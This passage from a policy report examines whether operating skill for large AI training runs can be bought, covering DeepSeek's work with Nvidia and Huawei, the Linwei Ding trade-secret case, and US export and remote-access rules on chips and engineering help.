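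Much of Huawei's other work on V4 has also concerned inference. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not American chip makers, early access to the model. Within hours of the release, Huawei's engineers explained in a livestream how they had adapted the new Ascend 950 chips and the company's software to V4, according to Chow and Chen in the *South China Morning Post*. This work helps customers run V4, but it doesn't show that Huawei can help them train a similar model.

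DeepSeek has since done a lot of the software work itself. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of six of its programming tools, including the one it had used to write much of V4's code. Shan and Patel describe the relationship as a trade in which Huawei supplies chips and basic software, and DeepSeek supplies demanding workloads and the engineers to make the chips useful for them. Shan and Patel now consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

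No one has yet shown that DeepSeek pretrained a leading model mainly on Huawei's chips, but V5 may be the next test. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily* reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) says that the plan includes pretraining but has not been officially confirmed.

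### What can the two cases show?

DeepSeek got a better result with Nvidia than with Huawei, but that doesn't show that Nvidia's engineers were better or that their help caused it. The comparison holds DeepSeek's general skill roughly constant, but the chips, software and models differed. DeepSeek's experience with each system also differed, because it had built its training software around Nvidia's chips before it tried Huawei's.

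If the *Financial Times*' sources were right, the Huawei case shows that a skilled customer and a vendor's engineers can work together and still fail. Even a buyer that is good at learning from others can't learn from experience the seller doesn't have, and neither side can quickly fix an immature chip. Having the vendor's engineers on site is therefore a poor predictor of whether the run will succeed.

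Neither case shows what the same help would do for a first-time developer. Such a developer has more waste to cut than DeepSeek had, but might not know enough to ask why an 8-bit sum was inaccurate, or to use the answer.

Nvidia's records could settle more of the question if they included the date of each suggestion and the training speed before and after DeepSeek adopted it. A successful V5 would be harder to interpret, because Huawei would have newer chips and more experienced engineers than it had in 2025, and DeepSeek would have adapted its methods to Ascend. Huawei's next customer may also be buying DeepSeek's experience as well as Huawei's, because DeepSeek's engineers have written some of the software that customer will use.

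## What could a state-backed actor with a stolen recipe buy?

A state-backed actor that has stolen a leading developer's recipe could probably buy most of the skill it needs to build a cluster of a few thousand GPUs and keep it running. It would have more trouble buying help with adapting the recipe to different chips, judging a run that goes wrong, or training on 100,000 GPUs. No public record describes a thief that tried to buy such help, so these conclusions are inferences, mostly from how lawful newcomers have fared. In the closest documented case, Google engineer Linwei Ding took documents about the company's AI computing systems rather than about its models.

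### What the recipe contains and what it lacks

A complete recipe would save a thief a lot of trial and error. Arcee lost ten days and about $2 million before it found settings that stopped the experts in Trinity Large from collapsing. A thief with the final settings would start with all six of Arcee's changes and wouldn't need to know which one worked. A recipe contains some of its owner's past judgement. If the thief also had the training logs, it would know roughly how the loss should fall. Gaperon's developers used that kind of knowledge to notice a problem with their data.

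Settings can also mislead someone who wasn't there when the owner used them. For example, a bug switched off Arcee's z-loss penalty, and the penalty turned out to disrupt training at anything near its planned strength. A thief who copied the original settings into software without the bug would probably have spoiled the run.

Some parts of a recipe work only on particular hardware. Upstage's batch of 13,440 stretches of text gave each of its 480 GPUs exactly 28. On 512 GPUs, each would get 26.25, so a thief would have to change the batch size by about 1%, which is probably harmless. Other changes are harder. A thief who tried to train DeepSeek's V3 on Huawei chips could keep the data mix and most of the model's design, but would have to rewrite much of the training code, which DeepSeek had fitted to Nvidia's chips and network. DeepSeek itself reportedly failed to train R2 on Huawei chips,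 even though it knew its own methods better than any thief could.

Bought services work best alongside a stolen recipe at the bottom two layers, building the cluster and keeping the machines healthy. A recipe contains little about either, and sellers can do most of that work without seeing the recipe. Bought services work less well for speeding up training, because the stolen code has to work well on the seller's machines and someone has to be able to change both the code and the machines.

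### Foreign clouds, domestic sellers and recruits

The best foreign clouds would offer the thief the most skill in those bottom two layers. CoreWeave says it serves nine of the ten leading developers, so a cloud's engineers may have worked on the victim's cluster. That experience would make their help unusually useful, but they would also be unusually likely to recognise the method. The thief would be training its model on machines controlled by a foreign company, possibly in a country whose government it had just stolen from. It could lose access to them at any time, as China lost its Soviet engineers in 1960.

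Domestic sellers are safer for the thief, but their skill varies. In China, which has the best-documented examples, Alibaba Cloud's engineers have had plenty of practice diagnosing slow jobs, whereas Huawei's reportedly couldn't fix R2's training run. A state can press a domestic company to help and keep quiet, but it can't as easily make up for a shortage of advanced chips, which limits what even a skilled domestic cloud can offer.

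A state with experienced developers may not need to buy much. It could give the recipe to a company such as ByteDance, which already runs very large jobs with little lost time. A lack of operating experience would then hardly hold the state back. A country without such companies would have to depend on foreign cloud providers, recruits or both.

Of the three sources, only recruits from leading laboratories could cover all four layers, including judging the run. A fairly small group may be enough for a moderate cluster, since the report on Trinity Large lists seven Prime Intellect engineers among its main authors. But recruits still need machines, and those from the laboratory that was robbed might recognise the stolen method at once. Some would refuse to use it. Recruits' skill may also be worth less after they move, as it was for surgeons at a new hospital and drilling crews with a new producer.

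| Source | Skill | Scale | Exposure | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud | Strong in building and repair | Thousands of GPUs; far more only under conspicuous contracts | A foreign company observes the job and perhaps part of the method | Access can end suddenly |
| Domestic cloud or chip maker | Varies widely | Limited by the country's chips | Mostly to domestic engineers | On companies the state can influence |
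| Recruits | Potentially all four layers | Need someone else's cluster | Each recruit may recognise the method and talk | On a few people who can leave |

A thief could combine these sources, for example by hiring a few people to adapt the code while a domestic cloud provider repairs the machines. This would cover more of the missing skill than any single source, but more people would learn about the project.

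### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents to a personal account. Over about a year he copied 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors based their charges on 105 of them.

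The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) divides the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three cover the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs for itself: the chip's internal workings, the machines and systems that use it, and the software that assigns TPUs to jobs. Two cover Google's GPU machines and the software that manages them. The other two cover the chip and software in Google's own network card.

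Ding had taken written descriptions of how Google makes thousands of chips work together, which is roughly what a thief with only a recipe would lack. None of the seven categories covers the data, settings or schedule for training a model.

Ding was also looking for work in China. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its technical chief for about $14,800 a month. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, reports that he and Rongshu's chairman drew up a plan to acquire Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They sought $5 million to $8 million, but three well-known investment firms turned them down, and Ding left in April 2023.

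By the end of May, Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to sell a cluster management system, software that assigns work to chips. In a document that Ding circulated in November 2023, the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding was offering to sell operating experience, or at least software based on it.

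Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer, but The Wire China reports that its list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputing company, a government think tank and a research institute of China Mobile. Ding told the head of MiraclePlus, the start-up programme he had joined, that a state-owned company in Shanghai would invest 10 million yuan and supply computing power if the head also took part. An internal memo from December 2023 shows that Zhisuan planned to sell to government agencies and universities.

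Google noticed new uploads that month. An investigator questioned Ding, who signed a statement saying he had deleted all confidential material, and Google closed the case. Three weeks later Google learned of his presentation to investors in Beijing, searched its records and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

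### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*).

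On 20 August, less than seven months after the espionage convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned them because the evidence didn't show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files in 2022 and 2023. The judge accepted that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), but found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets.

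The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision on espionage, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

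On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies. MiraclePlus denies that it ever invested in Zhisuan (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*), but the indictment describes an agreement to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

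### Could anyone have used Google's documents?

Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to develop (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). That may be true of the design, but running the finished system also takes experience that design documents seldom contain, such as knowing to suspect a slow machine that has passed every test.

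Much of the material also had the same weakness as a recipe written for other people's chips, because five of the seven categories concern hardware that Google designed for its own data centres. Customers who rent TPUs from Google don't need the chip's internal specifications. A Chinese chip designer might have learned from them, but it would then have had to design and manufacture a chip. The two GPU categories were probably more useful to a company that could get Nvidia chips. But the indictment lists design documents for the software, so Zhisuan's engineers would still have had to write and debug it.

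People in China who considered buying Ding's skill had similar doubts. A recruiter introduced him to six companies with little success. The recruiter also relayed one employer's worry that engineers used to Google's highly integrated in-house systems might not adapt well elsewhere. One of the investment firms that turned down Rongshu wanted a fuller explanation of how the system would work in practice. Employers and investors don't always give their real reasons, but both objections fit the evidence that experience loses value when people change partners.

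When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the staff about Google's internal library, Ding replied that confidentiality covered the documents but no longer covered the knowledge of someone who had left. This was his opinion, not a court ruling. Still, someone who wanted to run a cluster might have learned more from Ding's four years of experience than from 14,000 pages of documents, at least about the parts he had worked on. But he was a mid-level engineer, and his claim to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system was a sales pitch.

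We can't tell whether the plan would have worked, because the FBI stopped it six weeks after Ding's main presentation to investors. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, but they said that a product demonstration he gave MiraclePlus showed Google's technology instead of his own. The Straits Times says Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but no one has published a test of it.

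Documents about operating a cluster may be harder to protect than a recipe because more people need to read them. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, while the indictment describes access as restricted to people whose jobs required it. The jury convicted Ding, but the verdict doesn't establish how many people could read each document.

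The case is also a poor guide to what an intelligence service could achieve. The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Dorothy Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Law360, 2026). At the sentencing 12 days later, the same judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort" (*500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Mint). A state could choose the documents it wanted and give them to a company that already had a cluster and experienced staff. Ding's case does show that he thought this kind of knowledge was worth stealing and expected state-linked organisations to pay for it.

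### What can a cloud provider observe?

A provider can observe the size and length of a training job more easily than its content. It knows how many GPUs a customer rents and for how long, and it normally records failures, temperatures and network traffic. A provider learns more if it runs the job as a managed service, because its software also handles restarts and may monitor the training loss for jumps.

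A provider can use these records to estimate roughly how much computing went into a model. For example, Arcee's 2,048 GPUs could have done about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 33 days at full speed. If the provider guessed that the job ran at 10 to 40% of that speed, it would estimate between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The true figure was near the bottom of that range. Such an estimate is precise enough to tell a large new model from a small experiment.

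The provider normally can't tell where the method came from. It doesn't usually read the customer's code or data, and reading them might not settle the question, because a learning rate looks the same whether the customer found it by experiment, read it in a paper or stole it. Developers also often copy one another lawfully, as Arcee did when it chose an optimiser that Moonshot had used.

To recognise a stolen method, the provider would need something to compare it with. One of its engineers might have worked for the victim, or the victim might describe what to look for. But a developer would spread its secret methods further by describing them to every cloud company. The victim has better evidence of a theft in its own records, although a company can overlook that evidence for a long time, as Google did with Ding.

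A provider is most likely to learn about the method when the customer needs help with a hard fault. Alibaba's engineers found that even telling a cloud company which parts of the training code were important could reveal details of a model. A thief would have the same worry as an honest customer with a secret, and would also risk being reported.

That risk gives the victim only limited protection, because tools like Alibaba's let a provider do much of the repair work without reading the training code. The thief would lose help mainly with faults in the code itself. Those faults can be expensive, but a thief whose staff could read and change the code might find them without help.

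Only a very large contract would look suspicious because of its size. Many customers now rent clusters as large as Arcee's, but three months on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $860 million at $4 per GPU-hour. Few customers could sign such a contract, and a foreign cloud provider would have good reason to find out who was behind it. A provider in the thief's own country might not ask.

### Can a state pay for its mistakes?

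A state can afford waste that could ruin a start-up. In the earlier comparison of operators, poor fault handling on 4,096 GPUs cost $5 million to $9 million. Arcee might not have survived such a loss, but it would matter little to a government that had stolen a recipe. On clusters of this size, a state-backed thief that is bad at keeping machines healthy will be delayed but can still finish the training run.

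The delay grows quickly on larger clusters. On 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, the assumed weak operator would have a fault every 55 minutes. With hourly checkpoints, the job would often fail before reaching the next one. If machines never failed while they waited, a 30-day job would take the weak operator about 129 days, compared with 54 for the strong operator. The extra 75 days would cost about $120 million.

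A rich state could afford even that, but the job would also occupy 16,384 GPUs for another two and a half months. A country short of advanced chips would have to take them from its own companies. On 100,000 GPUs, ordinary restarts stop working, so waiting longer wouldn't help unless the thief also had fault-tolerant software like Meta's.

This obstacle may also shrink over time, because domestic sellers learn from every customer. When Alibaba's engineers trace a fault for a shopping company, they learn something they can use on a secret government project. Huawei's reported success in post-training V4, a year after the failed R2 runs, is a sign of such progress, though not yet of skill in pretraining.

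Judgement is the hardest skill to buy. Companies such as Amazon and DatologyAI sell some of it, but they wouldn't provide a team that had already trained a model like the stolen one. A thief would need such a team least if it repeated the owner's run exactly on similar chips, because the owner has already made most of the decisions.

A thief that wants to go beyond the stolen recipe will need operating experience much more than one that only follows it. New designs bring new problems, as Arcee found with Trinity Large and DeepSeek with V4, and the recipe wouldn't include solutions to problems its owner hadn't met yet. Operating experience therefore probably protects a leading developer's next model better than the one whose recipe was stolen, which the developer may be about to replace anyway.

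That protection also weakens with practice. A state that used a stolen recipe for one run and adapted it for the next would gain its own experience, including in judging runs. On an 80% learning curve, its fourth run would waste about a third less than its first, even if it had bought no help.

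## Which rules limit the sale of computing and engineering help?

As of late 2026, American rules control the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies most tightly and engineering advice least. Since November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence to rent Chinese companies more than about 750 H200-class GPUs in a foreign data centre. An American engineer who helps the same companies train a commercial model may not need a licence. Foreign governments can do little about help that one company in China sells to another.

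### Selling, renting and advising

Suppose a data centre in Singapore buys 1,000 Nvidia GPUs and rents them to a company in Shanghai. When the company's training job hangs, an engineer in California explains why on a video call. The chips were exported once, to Singapore, and the Shanghai company received only computing time and advice.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical information. In 2009 the bureau advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer none of these things. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

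Advice to a customer counts as an export of technology if it includes controlled design details of a chip, but a suggestion to look for one slow machine usually doesn't. Even when advice isn't an export, the regulations can restrict the engineer's work through separate limits on "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. These limits apply to what a person does, whether or not any controlled item changes hands.

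### The May 2025 guidance on training and support

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) applies the limits on US persons to AI training. It lists three activities that may need a licence. The first is supplying chips to a cloud company while knowing that it will use them to train models for Chinese parties. The second is when a cloud company switches chips it already has to that purpose. The third is when a US person provides "support", or does any work, that may assist such training. The same limits apply to training for parties from Macau and from the other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

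The guidance restricts all three activities only when the supplier, cloud company or engineer knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American who helps a Shanghai games company speed up its training therefore needs no licence under this guidance, unless there is reason to expect such a use.

The engineer can't avoid asking about the customer, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbids companies to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid information about a sale. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* advises clients to treat training for a Chinese customer as a red flag that requires further checks, but a customer with a plausible commercial purpose will often pass them. Nvidia reportedly helped DeepSeek in 2024, before BIS issued its guidance, and a House committee chairman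 later criticised that help.

Many skilled people also fall outside the limits on US persons. A Korean engineer working in Singapore for a Singaporean cloud company is not a US person. A foreign subsidiary of an American company generally is not one either, though its American employees are.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell some chips to China. It had previously refused licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications for these chips case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. For example, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

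Several conditions concern remote use. The exporter must name any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It must also describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its customers and keep out military users. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass the weights (the finished parameters) of any model trained on them to a user the application didn't name, unless the bureau agrees. This restriction is awkward for a cloud company because its customers change all the time and generally expect to keep the models they train.

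The duties fall on the exporter, which has to collect assurances from the buyer. They apply to every such application, even if the exporter suspects nothing. None of the conditions mentions engineering help, so Nvidia could send engineers to help a licensed buyer set up its H200 cluster, subject to the general limits on US persons.

The rule also treats Chinese companies more favourably at home than abroad. It applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and the bureau still presumes refusal for exports to a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. American officials who wanted to monitor how the chips were used might have preferred to favour data centres outside China.

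### The rental rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting access to chips they couldn't buy. The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal was worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly also trained models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

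The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, aims to limit remote access indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule applies even when the purpose isn't military, which makes it much broader than the 2025 guidance.

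The rule also applies to foreign data centres that already have the chips. An operator that starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips years earlier for another purpose. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get one.

"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A chip supplier must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including its checks on who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't explain its checks, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

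The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work.

Arcee trained Trinity Nano and Mini on up to 512 H200s each. That is under this limit, so a Chinese company could rent a cluster of that size without a licence. Upstage's 480 B200s would be over it, because each B200 counts for more than two H200s. INF Tech's cluster would be about seven times the limit.

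The 750-chip limit slows a training run of DeepSeek V3's size more than it prevents one. H200s calculate about as fast as the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3, so training V3 on 750 H200s would take about five months, compared with two on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. A model that needs 30 times as much computing would take more than twelve years on the same 750 H200s.

The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on TikTok, may be hard to police. A company could rent a large cluster for recommendations and use some of it to train a language model, and the operator would have to detect this from the pattern of work.

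The rule covers software and technology associated with the chips, so it can restrict the transfer of controlled technical information. It contains no general ban on advice, but if the data centre can't get a licence, its engineers will have no large Chinese training run to work on.

### Does the bureau have the power to do this?

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. It defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary decides the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access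 Security Act*).

The bill would impose no limit until the bureau wrote one. It would let the bureau act against negligent access without proving knowledge, though prosecutors would still have to meet the existing standard for a crime. Like the November rule, it concerns access to machines and has no provision on engineering advice.

The Senate has not passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Senate bill, which went to the Banking Committee, and lawyers still described it as "proposed" in mid-November 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

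This leaves the November rule open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had campaigned for the Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone, and then issued the rule without the Act. The bureau calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" on chips. That argument is strongest for new shipments, since the bureau already decides who may receive a chip and for what use. It is weaker for a foreign company that bought its chips lawfully and has only changed its customers.

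The bureau goes further and claims that large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since October 2023, when it restricted exports "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) pokes some fun at this claim, because the 2023 rule didn't mention rented computing and companies had built data centres assuming that renting was allowed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's account of past deals "contestable".

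| Measure | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Is engineering advice covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 guidance | Chip suppliers, cloud companies and US persons | Knowledge that a model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Yes, if a US person gives it |
| January 2026 H200 rule | Exporters, and Chinese buyers through their assurances | Any application under the easier policy | No specific term |
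| November 2026 rental rule | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Knowledge of large rentals to companies from China or other embargoed countries | Only if it transfers controlled technology |
| Remote Access Security Act (not law) | Whoever the bureau's later rules name | Knowing, reckless or negligent access | No |

### Must a cloud company identify its customers?

The November rule comes close to requiring foreign data centres to identify their customers, because their suppliers now have to ask about those customers. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) interprets the new control as applying to operators outside the United States. If that is right, the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents 2,000 GPUs in Texas, but would cover the same company if it rented them in Malaysia.

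In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

In June 2026 two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). American providers therefore seem to have been unsure whether they were allowed or required to report a suspicious customer.

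### Allied countries and domestic sellers

America's allies have concentrated on the machines that make chips. Japan and the Netherlands both began requiring licences to export advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. The European Union also controls "technical assistance", which it defines broadly to include advice, training and passing on working skills. But its members require permission only when the help relates to listed goods and may serve certain military or weapons uses. As in the American guidance, the rule usually doesn't cover advice given for a commercial purpose.

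The American rule on rented GPUs applies directly in allied countries. A data centre in Rotterdam or Osaka with Nvidia chips needs an American licence for large rentals to Chinese customers, whatever its own government requires. Other governments can help by collecting information. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

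None of these governments can inspect a data centre in Shenzhen without China's consent. American law still applies to American chips inside China and forbids some changes of use, but American officials may never hear about it if Alibaba Cloud's engineers help another Chinese company on a domestic cluster. If the chips are Huawei's, the foreign governments also have no supplier to press for information.

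### What happened when the engineers left China's chip plants?

Chipmaking offers a partial test of denying engineering help. On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule that its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) later revised. Within days, US persons needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at plants in China. For the memory chips used in solid-state drives, "advanced" meant 128 or more layers of memory cells. The requirement depended on what the plant could make, so engineers needed a licence even if the plant's customers were civilian.

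Equipment makers responded immediately. Lam Research and KLA, both American, stopped supporting machines at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of such memory chips, and withdrew staff. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits on chips, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

YMTC reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff in early 2023, but it kept making advanced chips. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a product on sale in late 2022 and one with about 270 working layers in early 2025. In 2023 TechInsights also found that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the main processor in a new Huawei phone with a 7-nanometre process, which is much more advanced than the level at which the American limits began.

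These chips show that the two companies kept a good deal of skill, but not how much the withdrawal hurt production. Neither company publishes how many advanced chips its plants had to throw away or how long the machines stood idle, and those figures can't be worked out from the chips on sale.

SMIC's sales fell from about $7.3 billion in 2022 to $6.3 billion in 2023, then recovered to $8.0 billion in 2024. Part of the fall would probably have happened even without the rules, because chipmakers around the world sold less in 2023 after customers bought too many chips during the pandemic.

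The rule that led the engineers to leave also restricted new machines and parts, and the United States put further restrictions on YMTC in December 2022. On the other hand, Chinese plants had stockpiled equipment, the state was spending heavily on domestic suppliers, and ASML's non-American engineers could still service many machines. Giorcelli and Li had a comparison group for their study of Chinese steel plants, but nobody studying these chipmakers has one that lost only its American engineers.

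Both companies also had time to learn before the foreign engineers left, as the trained steel plants did. They had worked beside those engineers for years, and SMIC had already made simpler 7-nanometre chips by mid-2022. A newcomer that lost its cloud provider in the second month of its first training run would be much worse off, because it would lose the machines as well as the engineers' help.

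### What would stricter rules cost?

Identity checks are the easiest proposal to defend. They would make it harder for a state-backed thief to rent a large foreign cluster under its own name, and banks already run similar checks. But the thief could use a front company with no visible link to its government, so a provider would have to investigate who owns the customer as well as check its documents.

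These checks take up a larger share of an honest newcomer's budget than of a large company's. Suppose a full ownership check costs $50,000. It would add less than 1% to the cost of machine time for Trinity Large, but more than a quarter to the cost of renting 64 GPUs for a month at $4 per GPU-hour. A minimum size like the one in the November rule avoids most of that burden, and a thief with 64 GPUs couldn't do much with a leading developer's recipe.

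Small cloud companies have a similar complaint. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian neocloud may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American hyperscaler building in Malaysia doesn't need. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts that another part of the rule will immediately disrupt some Israeli chip designers.

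Mandatory reporting of very large training runs would burden few companies, because few can afford such runs. An American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for foreign customers' runs. That is more than 70 times the size of Trinity Large's run. A run at the threshold would cost about $150 million on B200s working at a third of their maximum speed, at $4 per GPU-hour. A rule with this threshold would almost never apply to honest newcomers, though it might apply to a thief repeating a leading developer's latest run.

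A report is useful only if someone acts on it. Officials wouldn't learn from it where the training recipe came from, or about runs on domestic clusters. A customer could also split its work between providers. Some wouldn't, because training across separate clusters is harder, especially for a thief with little operating experience.

Requiring licences for engineering support would be the most direct way to restrict the sale of operating experience. The bureau could copy the chipmaking rule and require a licence for any US person who supports a large Chinese training run, whatever its purpose. The rules would then cover advice as well as rentals, at least for Americans. This might also stop vendor engineers from helping with large clusters inside China, which the rental rule does little to prevent.

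Engineers can't apply for a licence each time a job fails. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs costs almost $200,000 a day at $4 per GPU-hour, so a month's wait would cost nearly as much as Trinity Large's whole run. Officials would have to approve support in advance, along with the machines, and decide what counts as support. A visiting team clearly does, but Nvidia publishes manuals and diagnostic tests for everyone, and PyTorch's maintainers fix faults without knowing whom they are helping. Officials could exempt free software to avoid hurting newcomers everywhere, but that would leave much of the skill unrestricted.

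Adding terms on engineering help to licences that companies already need would be cheaper than creating a separate system. The bureau could ask an applicant under the H200 or rental rule to list the engineers' tasks and keep a record of serious faults. Officials would then learn how much help these customers use, which nobody outside the companies now knows. The terms wouldn't cover existing clusters in China or those built with Huawei's chips.

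All these measures would cost American companies some revenue. A licence-free cluster of 750 GPUs is worth about $26 million a year at $4 per GPU-hour, and INF Tech's single deal was worth about four times that. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the H200 rule in a bureau press release, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem". *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that China was "rejecting" the H200. If he was right, Chinese policy was already preventing some of the Nvidia sales that the American rule allowed.

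American rules that stop Chinese customers from buying abroad also give Chinese sellers practice. Suppose a Chinese cloud company has supported 10 large runs, and a rule sends it another 10 that would have gone abroad. On an 80% learning curve, this doubling of experience would cut its waste and repair costs per run by 20%. Huawei has already gained from DeepSeek's software work in a similar way.

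But China was already pressing its companies to use domestic chips, so American rules are not the only cause of that practice. Chinese sellers also have to get the chips before their engineers can learn from running them. Limits on rented computing therefore delay a rival most while its own chips are scarce, and less as its factories catch up.
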